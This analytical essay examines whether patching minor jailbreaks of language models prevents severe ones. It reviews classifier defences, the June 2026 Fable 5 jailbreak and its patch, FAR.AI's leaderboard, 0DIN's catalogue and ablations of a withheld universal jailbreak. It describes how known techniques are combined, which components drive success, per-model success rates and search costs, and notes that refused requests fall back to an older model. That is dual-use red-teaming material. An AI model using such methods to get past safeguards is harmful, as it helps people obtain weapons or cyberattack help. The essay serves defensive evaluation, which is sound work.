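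They later measured each layer's contribution on a random sample of prompts from their testing programme. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with refusal training to about 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is probably low because the testers often changed the meaning of a question while trying to disguise it. Even so, refusal training made little difference against people who were trying hard.

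In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tried the resulting prompts on five small open models. They then trained probes on each model's internal activations to predict whether a given jailbreak would succeed before the model had written anything. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

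When the training data included every method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then held back one of the ten most successful methods at a time and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and in many cases the probes did worse than guessing, because the signs of a successful attack among the familiar methods tended to indicate a failed one for the new method. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which the probes transferred better.

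An earlier version of the study, by Kirch, Field and Casper (2024), shows the drop on a single model. The simplest probe was right 93% of the time on familiar jailbreak methods but averaged 64% on unfamiliar ones.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt rather than one shared weakness. If so, patching one method may leave the others working, which makes it less likely that minor patches will eventually cover them all.

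I would not read the study as showing that classifiers can't generalise, however.

The probes had to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, while a safety classifier only has to detect a dangerous request. Thirty-five jailbreak methods might each work for a different reason and still all be used to request help making the same nerve agent.

### Training from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in early 2025, rely on that possibility. Their training starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. For example, the rules on chemical weapons allow listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, but block content on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

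A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category. The developer then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another automated process generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The developer trains the classifiers on all of this, along with a large pool of harmless material.

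Known jailbreaks still matter in a system built on rules. A newly reported technique, however trivial the request it came with, can be used to write training examples for every subject the constitution forbids. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when they were trained on more rewriting methods. This is indirect evidence that training on more known techniques also protects against other techniques, although many of the rewriting methods were ordinary ones such as translation.

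The classifiers also did well against unfamiliar techniques. Sharma and colleagues tested them on 5,681 held-out attempts that used techniques and rewriting methods absent from the rewriting stage of training, including some entirely new jailbreaks. In these automated tests, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and under 5% with them, a reduction of at least 17-fold. Rapid Response achieved a similar reduction, but against altered versions of strategies it had already seen. The two tests used different models, attacks and grading, so the results don't show which approach is better. They do suggest that a classifier trained to recognize dangerous content can block a wider range of attacks than one trained to recognize a few specific attacks.

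Human testers are harder to defend against than a fixed set of prompts. Anthropic has run several large rounds of human testing on successive systems, including these three.

| | Prototype | Public demo, February 2025 | Final successor system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hours of attack | 4,720 | 3,700 | 1,736 |
| Questions a universal jailbreak had to answer | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 | 0 |
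| Rewards | $95,000 | $55,000 | Not stated |
| Traffic refused | About 44% | Not stated | 0.05% |

About 183 people actively tested the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000, and sent in 113 reports. They spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours on it (90% confidence interval). No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes it far too strict to sell.

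Partial successes were common, though. Nine reports got answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. More than 30 reports got an answer to the easiest question, and only four got one to the hardest. Many of the best scores came from exploiting the automated grading with answers that earned points without being very useful. By Anthropic's severity grades, the testers found many narrow jailbreaks but no universal one.

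Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success matters less when a weapon takes many steps to make. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. The chance of getting all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They assume that the steps are independent and equally difficult, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The testers found some questions far easier than others, which contradicts the second assumption. An attacker may also already know the easy steps and need help with only one.

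An improved version of the classifiers reduced refusals to a usable level. With it, the model refused 0.38 percentage points more of Anthropic's ordinary traffic than it did without classifiers, and cost 23.7% more to run. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by classifiers, and 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

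Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the demo so that everyone faced the same target. Participants also got immediate feedback from an automated grader, whereas a real attacker would have to try a recipe to learn whether it worked. Both choices made the attackers' job easier. They also mean the demo can't show what patching would have achieved. If Anthropic had run two copies and patched only one as participants found minor jailbreaks, it could have compared how long each lasted. None of these tests made that comparison, which would be about the most direct way to find out whether patching minor jailbreaks prevents severe ones.

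### From patching examples to changing the design

Earlier finds can also help by prompting a redesign, as they did with the January 2026 successor. Cunningham and colleagues responded to attacks on the older system by switching from its two classifiers to the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. They could instead have trained the two classifiers on more examples of those attacks.

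They did this by having their standard input classifier read the answers as well, without any special training for the new role. Serious vulnerabilities dropped, though some of the drop may have come from using a larger model to read the answers, which also made the system about 50% more expensive to run. Still, letting the classifier read the answers affected a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody had reported. But the discoveries that led to the redesign came from demanding tests, and it isn't clear that many minor reports would have revealed the same flaw.

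Later changes mostly made the system cheaper to run, and the final version costs 3.5% as much to run as the older classifiers. Part of its strength comes from combining a probe on the model's activations with a separate classifier. Their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, after 30 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, the lowest rate of any version, but one find is very little evidence. The previous version had five in 569,000. If the final system had been exactly as easy to break, testers would have expected about 1.7 finds, and they would have had one or none nearly half the time. The final system could therefore be stronger than the previous one, or equally strong and much cheaper to run.

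### What patches cost

All five Rapid Response methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable, and guard fine-tuning had the smallest. Its increase may be larger in practice, because they took the harmless training prompts from WildChat, the same collection they used to count refusals, and a developer's customers may ask for different things. They acknowledge that part of the result may reflect the classifier getting better at WildChat in particular.

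A patch also affects some users more than the average suggests. Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers had a small effect on ordinary traffic but a more noticeable one on questions about chemistry. A chemist may run into a chemical weapons classifier every week, even though someone asking for a dinner recipe will never notice it. Much of the inconvenience from the Fable 5 patch likewise fell on programmers.

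Small increases in wrongful refusals add up if a developer patches often. Suppose each patch wrongly blocks another 0.02% of harmless requests. After 50 patches, if no two block the same requests, the developer is refusing an extra 1% of harmless requests, or 10,000 in every million. Eventually customers leave or the developer loosens the classifier.

Developers can avoid this by resetting the classifier's threshold, the score above which it blocks a request. Peng and colleagues did so after guard fine-tuning, to bring refusals back to their original level. But a higher threshold can let through attacks that the old classifier would have caught. Their benchmark wouldn't have detected that, since it tested only the six strategies the patch was meant to block. To learn what a patch did, a developer has to rerun old attacks as well as new ones.

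*Rapid Poison* reports that attackers can corrupt the pipeline so that the retrained classifier makes the mistakes they want.

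## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026 and its patch

Peng and colleagues tested their patches on a benchmark, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic had to patch a commercial model, Claude Fable 5, while a US government order kept it off the market. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was harmless, but officials thought it was dangerous, so Anthropic had to meet a political demand as well as fix a technical problem.

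### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the system card, its launch report on the models' tests, Anthropic therefore rated Fable 5 about level with Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and Mythos 5 far ahead. A jailbreak of Fable 5 helps an attacker much only if it unlocks abilities beyond those of Opus 4.8, which anyone can already use.

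Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and received its approval, according to a person close to the company cited by Reuters (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards within days. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* compiles several outlets' reporting and dates Amazon's warning to senior officials to Thursday 11 June. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). White House officials then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the findings, and it replied that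 it believed someone could strip away Fable 5's guardrails.

Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of unsuccessful attempts to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The next day, David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, gave the administration's version on X, writing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Tom's Hardware reports. Sacks added that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak.

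Even if Sacks is right about the offer, Anthropic could hardly have fixed anything that afternoon. The only quick option was to withdraw the model, because a patch required training a classifier and checking it against harmless traffic. Anthropic announced the finished patch 18 days later.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A script that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was using to message Fable 5 about once a minute lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

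Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power, and other experts doubted that it covers a model people use remotely.

### What Amazon found, and what officials feared

The Amazon report seems never to have become public. The fullest outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic showed her the report privately. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic isn't paying her.

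Moussouris writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers still got it to produce fixes. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test those fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak, though he thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government asked.

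Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

But the flaws in the test code may have been easy to find. Publicly known flaws may have appeared in the model's training data, and planted flaws may be easier to spot than ones that have survived years of expert review. To find out whether the technique gives access to the stronger model's extra abilities, someone would have to try it on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its announcement describes no such test.

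According to Fortune (2026), officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, while Anthropic argued that other available models could easily do the same things. In his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick attributed the order to fears that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, although it wasn't clear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that nobody in the White House had raised this with the company.

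So Anthropic was judging the answers that Amazon got, while the government was judging the model behind the safeguards. Sacks's argument that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", as CNAS quotes the administration, doesn't help to decide between them. A reporter's credibility makes it more likely that the technique works, which Anthropic had already confirmed, but it doesn't show how much an attacker gains from it. The NSA's opinion is more relevant to that question, but the agency seems to have published nothing that others could check.

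Both sides also had other reasons for their positions. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, and its newest product was offline. The administration had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were driving the order. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Their support carries some weight, but Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledges that the others hadn't read the Amazon report.

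Lutnick began to relax the order on 26 June. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), he cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). His post does not show whether officials still considered the jailbreak severe.

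Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testers, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the testers thought that of the old safeguards, the Amazon finding probably didn't alarm them much. But the quoted words are Anthropic's description of their opinion, published on the day it got its model back.

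### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique still gets past the new classifier in fewer than 1% of cases, and that in those cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts its figure of over 99% is based on, or how much they varied. Either one successful attack in 200 attempts or 100 in 20,000 would support the figure, but with only 200 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be near 3%. Variation matters more, because the Rapid Response patches generally did worse on altered attacks. If Anthropic's test prompts closely resembled Amazon's, the figure is a poor guide to how often an attacker who changed them would succeed.

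The figure doesn't cover protection against other jailbreaks. Measuring that would require running a varied set of them on Fable 5 before and after the patch, with the same harmful requests each time.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) may provide the pre-patch half of that experiment. It covers four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of attempts and had every apparent success judged a second time. The study dates from June, when the public could use Fable 5 only for its first four days, so they presumably tested the original safeguards. Repeating the same attacks in July would have shown directly how far the patch's protection extended, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

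When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5, answers instead. Anthropic says other public models could find those flaws without any bypass. Someone who repeats Amazon's work today may therefore get much the same answer from the older model as Fable 5 would have given.

By Anthropic's own account, blocking these particular requests barely hinders an attacker. The patch prevents harm only if the technique, applied to harder code, would have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. Officials feared that it would, but Anthropic said nobody had shown this. Evidence that the jailbreak was minor is therefore also evidence that patching it did little to make anyone safer.

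### Who paid for the patch

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier blocks. Fable 5 was already strict before the suspension. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Users complained again after Fable 5 returned. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions censored. The patch targeted a cybersecurity technique, so the biology complaints are a reason to treat these impressions with caution. Some users may have been noticing blocks that had existed since launch.

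In June, Moussouris predicted that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour in the report, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction looks too pessimistic if "fix" means blocking the technique as reported, but the second came true, at least for a while. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the organisations most in need of help will get a weaker model for their security work, and most will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can keep using GPT-5.5 or a foreign model. She also thinks every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards so that the government doesn't single it out.

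Moussouris's argument needs one qualification, because a blocked defender still gets an answer from Opus 4.8. If that answer is as good as Fable 5's would have been, the patch has little effect on defenders or attackers. If Fable 5's answer would have been much better, both lose something. The patch can be useless against attackers and ruinous for defenders on the same request only if attackers have other strong models and defenders don't. Moussouris believes attackers do have them, but defenders can generally use those models too, if their employers allow it. The block still causes delay and annoyance either way.

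### What has happened since July

Anthropic has released two successors to Fable 5. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of its draft severity scale, so the statement does not rule out jailbreaks of high severity or below. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at cyber tasks. Even so, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, which would put overblocking below its level before the Amazon patch.

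Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust.

| Release | How much the safeguards block | What Anthropic reports about jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
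| Fable 5, 9 June | A larger safety margin than in any earlier launch | No universal jailbreak found |
| Fable 5 with the new classifier, 1 July | More harmless coding requests than before | Amazon's technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| Fable 5.1, September | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch | No evidence of a critical jailbreak |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 | Safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's |

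The drawback of the June patch may therefore have been temporary. But a classifier may block less either because it has become better at telling attackers from programmers or because its makers have narrowed the safety margin. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique gave access only to work inside that margin, so a narrower margin might mean that Fable 5.2 does the same work for anyone who asks. Help Net Security reports no test of the June technique on the new model.

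The same technique would also matter more now if it still worked. Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in Anthropic's own test. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. Blocked cyber requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8, so a jailbreak could now give a user more additional capability than it could in June.

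There appears to be no public list of jailbreaks found in Fable 5 and its successors since July, let alone one with severity grades. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 when it announced the model's return, but doesn't seem to have published the results. The public therefore can't tell whether later jailbreaks were severe or whether the June patch stopped any of them.

Anthropic's September statement doesn't show whether the patch protected against severe jailbreaks. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before the patch either, so the reported results before and after it are much the same. By September Anthropic had also changed the model, the classifiers and the safety margin, and any of these changes could have made severe jailbreaks rarer or more common. There is no unpatched Fable 5 in use by the same public for comparison.

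The case gives somewhat better support to the idea that minor jailbreaks make developers better prepared. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, and to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing. These measures could reduce how long a severe jailbreak stays usable, even one that has nothing in common with Amazon's. But an export ban prompted them, and most minor reports bring no comparable pressure, so a developer that quietly closes fifty such reports may learn much less than Anthropic did from this one.

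### The eleven jailbreaks that 0DIN already had

An AI hacker also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in its first week, the same week as Amazon's finding. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that the hacker hadn't found a real jailbreak.

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Its report *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that eleven of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day. From the same catalogue, 91 had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. If those numbers are comparable, Anthropic blocked most of the old techniques in two releases, but some still worked on a model with the company's strongest safeguards yet.

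Hall leaves out most of what a reader would need to check this. He doesn't grade the jailbreaks by severity, so all eleven could be minor. He also doesn't give the size of the catalogue, define "worked", or say which subjects the jailbreaks covered and whether Fable 5 itself wrote the answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting the new model or a lesser one, so Opus 4.8 might have produced some of the eleven successes.

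It is also unclear whether 0DIN finished the test. Hall writes that 0DIN completed its run before Anthropic cut off access, but also that the suspension ended the testing early, so 11 is a minimum. If the run was incomplete, the number could have fallen from 91 to 11 partly because 0DIN never tried some of the jailbreaks.

He is probably also wrong about the cause of the suspension. He attributes it to the hacker's viral jailbreak, but Anthropic and most press reports attribute it to Amazon's. 0DIN sells testing tools, which the article advertises between its findings, so the company benefits if readers worry about known jailbreaks, though that doesn't make the count false.

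Hall promised that 0DIN would test Fable 5 again once it came back. Rerunning the eleven on the patched model would be more informative than the 99% figure, because Anthropic didn't build the patch to stop them. 0DIN doesn't appear to have published the results of such a rerun.

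## Whether severe jailbreaks reuse known weaknesses

0DIN's eleven jailbreaks were old techniques that still worked on a new model. If people usually build severe jailbreaks out of old techniques, a developer can make later attacks harder by blocking those techniques now, even when each one looks trivial. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) takes roughly this view and treats new attacks as recombinations of old skills. But if severe jailbreaks usually depend on techniques nobody has seen before, patching old ones will do little to stop them.

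### Universal jailbreaks from public parts

In July 2026, FAR.AI launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks model safeguards. According to the announcement, FAR.AI's researchers gathered more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. They then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The table counts the attacks that met FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak.

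| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

For cyberattacks alone, the cost on Grok fell to $24. Some of the successful attacks used parts that anyone could find by searching for about fifteen minutes, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

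The dollar figures estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend on the search. For the two strongest models, the figure is a minimum, because FAR.AI searched up to that amount and found nothing. The true cost could be $15,000 or several million.

To build a good jailbreak, an attacker needs to know which public techniques work well together, because most random combinations fail. On Grok, about 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Patching one technique can therefore break combinations that took an expert some time to work out.

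The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are very unlikely to be luck. If Fable 5 had been as vulnerable as Gemini, the random attacks would have produced about 18 universal jailbreaks. Finding none in 1,000 suggests that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks are universal jailbreaks. So developers can defend a model against known techniques even when an attacker mixes them. This doesn't contradict 0DIN's claim about Fable 5, because a technique can succeed on a few requests but far fewer than three quarters.

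### What a search of known parts can't find

FAR.AI concludes that every weakness it found "belongs to a known class of attack" and already has a defense. It built its attacks from known techniques, so it was very unlikely to find any other kind. The leaderboard shows that known techniques are enough to break two leading models, but not how often severe jailbreaks in general are built from them.

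FAR.AI's search missed some severe jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, and the UK AI Security Institute had already jailbroken Fable 5 within hours. The techniques behind both jailbreaks seem to be unpublished. They may combine old techniques more skilfully than FAR.AI's software does, or they may rely on something new. This is a serious gap in the evidence because the developers of these models have already dealt with most of the low-effort attacks.

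FAR.AI warns that the leaderboard doesn't certify any model as secure, and it deliberately withheld some attacks. Safeguards that hold at first can also weaken under sustained pressure, as those against chemical and biological misuse did in tests by the security company Gray Swan, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Attackers can also know about a technique before the developer does. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, in The Indian Express, reports that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it to themselves so that AI companies can't fix it. Patching every publicly documented technique wouldn't fix the ones kept secret.

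Rohin Shah, who directs work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, objected that FAR.AI's results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that FAR.AI measured how broadly jailbreaks worked, not how dangerous they were. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale covers both. According to Tom's Hardware, its top score for capability gain goes to a jailbreak that makes a model about as good at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. A prompt that got Grok to answer 80% of cyber requests with tutorial material would count as one of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks but score zero on the Forum's scale.

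Still, a technique that gets a model to answer most questions in a domain will probably get it to answer some of the dangerous ones too, if the model knows the answers. The severity of the 448 jailbreaks on Grok is best treated as unknown, because nobody has published grades for them.

### One withheld prompt on 23 models

Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak without setting out to combine known techniques, so his case is a fairer test of whether severe jailbreaks reuse them. In September 2025 he was building a tool for AI safety research and wondered whether someone could misuse one of its prompts. After two or three hours of changes, the prompt reliably got one model to answer harmful requests. Within about three days, he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He searched the research literature only afterwards and found that other people had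 already documented every component.

This is a single case, and hindsight makes it easier to fit a prompt into existing categories, especially broad ones. But another jailbreaker independently wrote a similar prompt a little later, which suggests that people keep finding the same weaknesses.

Barton-Cooper has withheld the prompt from the public. In 2026 he tested it on 23 models from seven developers, using 179 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An automated grader scored the answers, and he counted only answers that got full marks. Where he could, he ran each model both with and without written reasoning.

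| Developer | Model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
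| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 | Not tested | 11.2% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |

A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the biology answers from Gemini and Grok. The biologist found that some instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but also that the models gave extensive, actionable detail on subjects with a particularly high risk of misuse.

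Newer models from most of these developers resist the prompt much better than older ones, but DeepSeek's don't. FAR.AI had seen the same thing with a different jailbreak. Its *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek V4 Pro worked on the new model unchanged. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain FAR.AI tested. A developer evidently can't count on a new release to remove a known weakness that nobody has fixed.

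### What happened after the report

Barton-Cooper began reporting his jailbreak in September 2025, through official channels where developers had them and informal ones where they didn't. Some developers fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing models that had it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered a quarter to a third of the requests, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 16% with reasoning off and 3% with it on.

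SpaceXAI's response is the hardest to interpret. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. That autumn he had found Grok 4 to be one of the easiest models to jailbreak, but it answered only 11% of the requests when he later ran the full test. He also noticed that the reasoning of Grok models now often mentioned a flag for biological risk just before a refusal. He thinks SpaceXAI may have patched his jailbreak specifically, but the company hasn't confirmed it.

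Whatever SpaceXAI changed did not protect Grok against a wide range of jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer in the test of Barton-Cooper's prompt, and it was incomplete. But the same model had more universal jailbreaks than any other on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than Grok 4.5 against Barton-Cooper's prompt but better against FAR.AI's attacks.

The two tests ranked the models differently, even though both used combinations of known techniques. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests used different requests and grading, and SpaceXAI could have strengthened Grok 4.5 between them. Even so, the difference is a clear reason not to assume that a model that resists one severe jailbreak will resist similar ones. A developer could block the prompt Barton-Cooper reported almost perfectly and still have to deal with hundreds of other combinations.

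### Removing one component at a time

To find out which parts of the prompt mattered, Barton-Cooper removed its six components one at a time and reran the prompt on some of the older models, with reasoning off. Removing one component cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, to almost zero. Without that component, Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 47% of the requests, about half as many as before. Another component made no difference on any model. Each of the other four affected the results on at least one model, but the important components varied from model to model.

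These results are encouraging for a developer whose model resembles Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since blocking a single technique could have stopped a universal jailbreak. Google would have had to block more than one. This difference between models also makes it harder for developers to share patches, because a component that is essential to a jailbreak on one company's model may hardly matter on another's.

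Removing a component also shortens the prompt, and Barton-Cooper couldn't fully separate the two effects. Removal is also an easier test for the defender than a real patch would be, because he didn't replace the missing component, while an attacker whose technique stops working will try another.

### Old attacks on three Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco, a researcher at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested one developer's models over a longer period. He began in June 2026 with four published families of attack on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later ran two of the four on Fable 5.1. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and he counted it only if at least four found the answer harmful.

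| Family of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasive rewording, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search guided by the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The results for the fixed disguises are the best evidence that developers can close known weaknesses. These disguises are well documented and don't change in response to a refusal. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, they produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5.

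The persuasive rewordings show that a weakness can also come back. With the same 7,826 requests, they succeeded 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1. A test of this family in June could reasonably have led Anthropic to consider the problem almost solved, but by the next release it was worse than on Opus 4.8.

Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Franco used a newer AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, and better-written attacks would raise the success rate. Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the attempts in the two families that he ran on every model, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Among rewordings that got an answer, the success rate still rose from 0.7% on Fable 5 to 9.5% on Fable 5.1. For automated search, counting only answered attempts removes most of the gap, with success rates of 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1.

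Fable 5.1 improved elsewhere, with automated search succeeding on 5.5% of child safety requests, down from 10.2% against Fable 5. Franco reads this as a sign that targeted fixes work but don't necessarily help with anything else.

Few of these successes would count as severe exploits. His ten categories include insults and financial advice as well as malware, and many of the harmful answers give an attacker nothing new. In exploit development, where a jailbreak of a strong model could be very dangerous, 21.9% of attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 and none on either Fable model. He also didn't account for the output filters and monitoring around a commercial model, which would lower the real rates further.

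### A model of parts and substitutes

A simple hypothetical model shows when closing known techniques helps. Suppose an attack needs k parts, and patches close each part with probability q, independently of the others. The attack survives only if every part stays open, which happens with probability (1−q)^k, so the patches block it with probability 1−(1−q)^k.

Suppose an attack combines five techniques and fails if any one of them has been patched. If each technique has an independent 30% chance of having been patched, the developer would stop the attack 83% of the time (1−0.7⁵).

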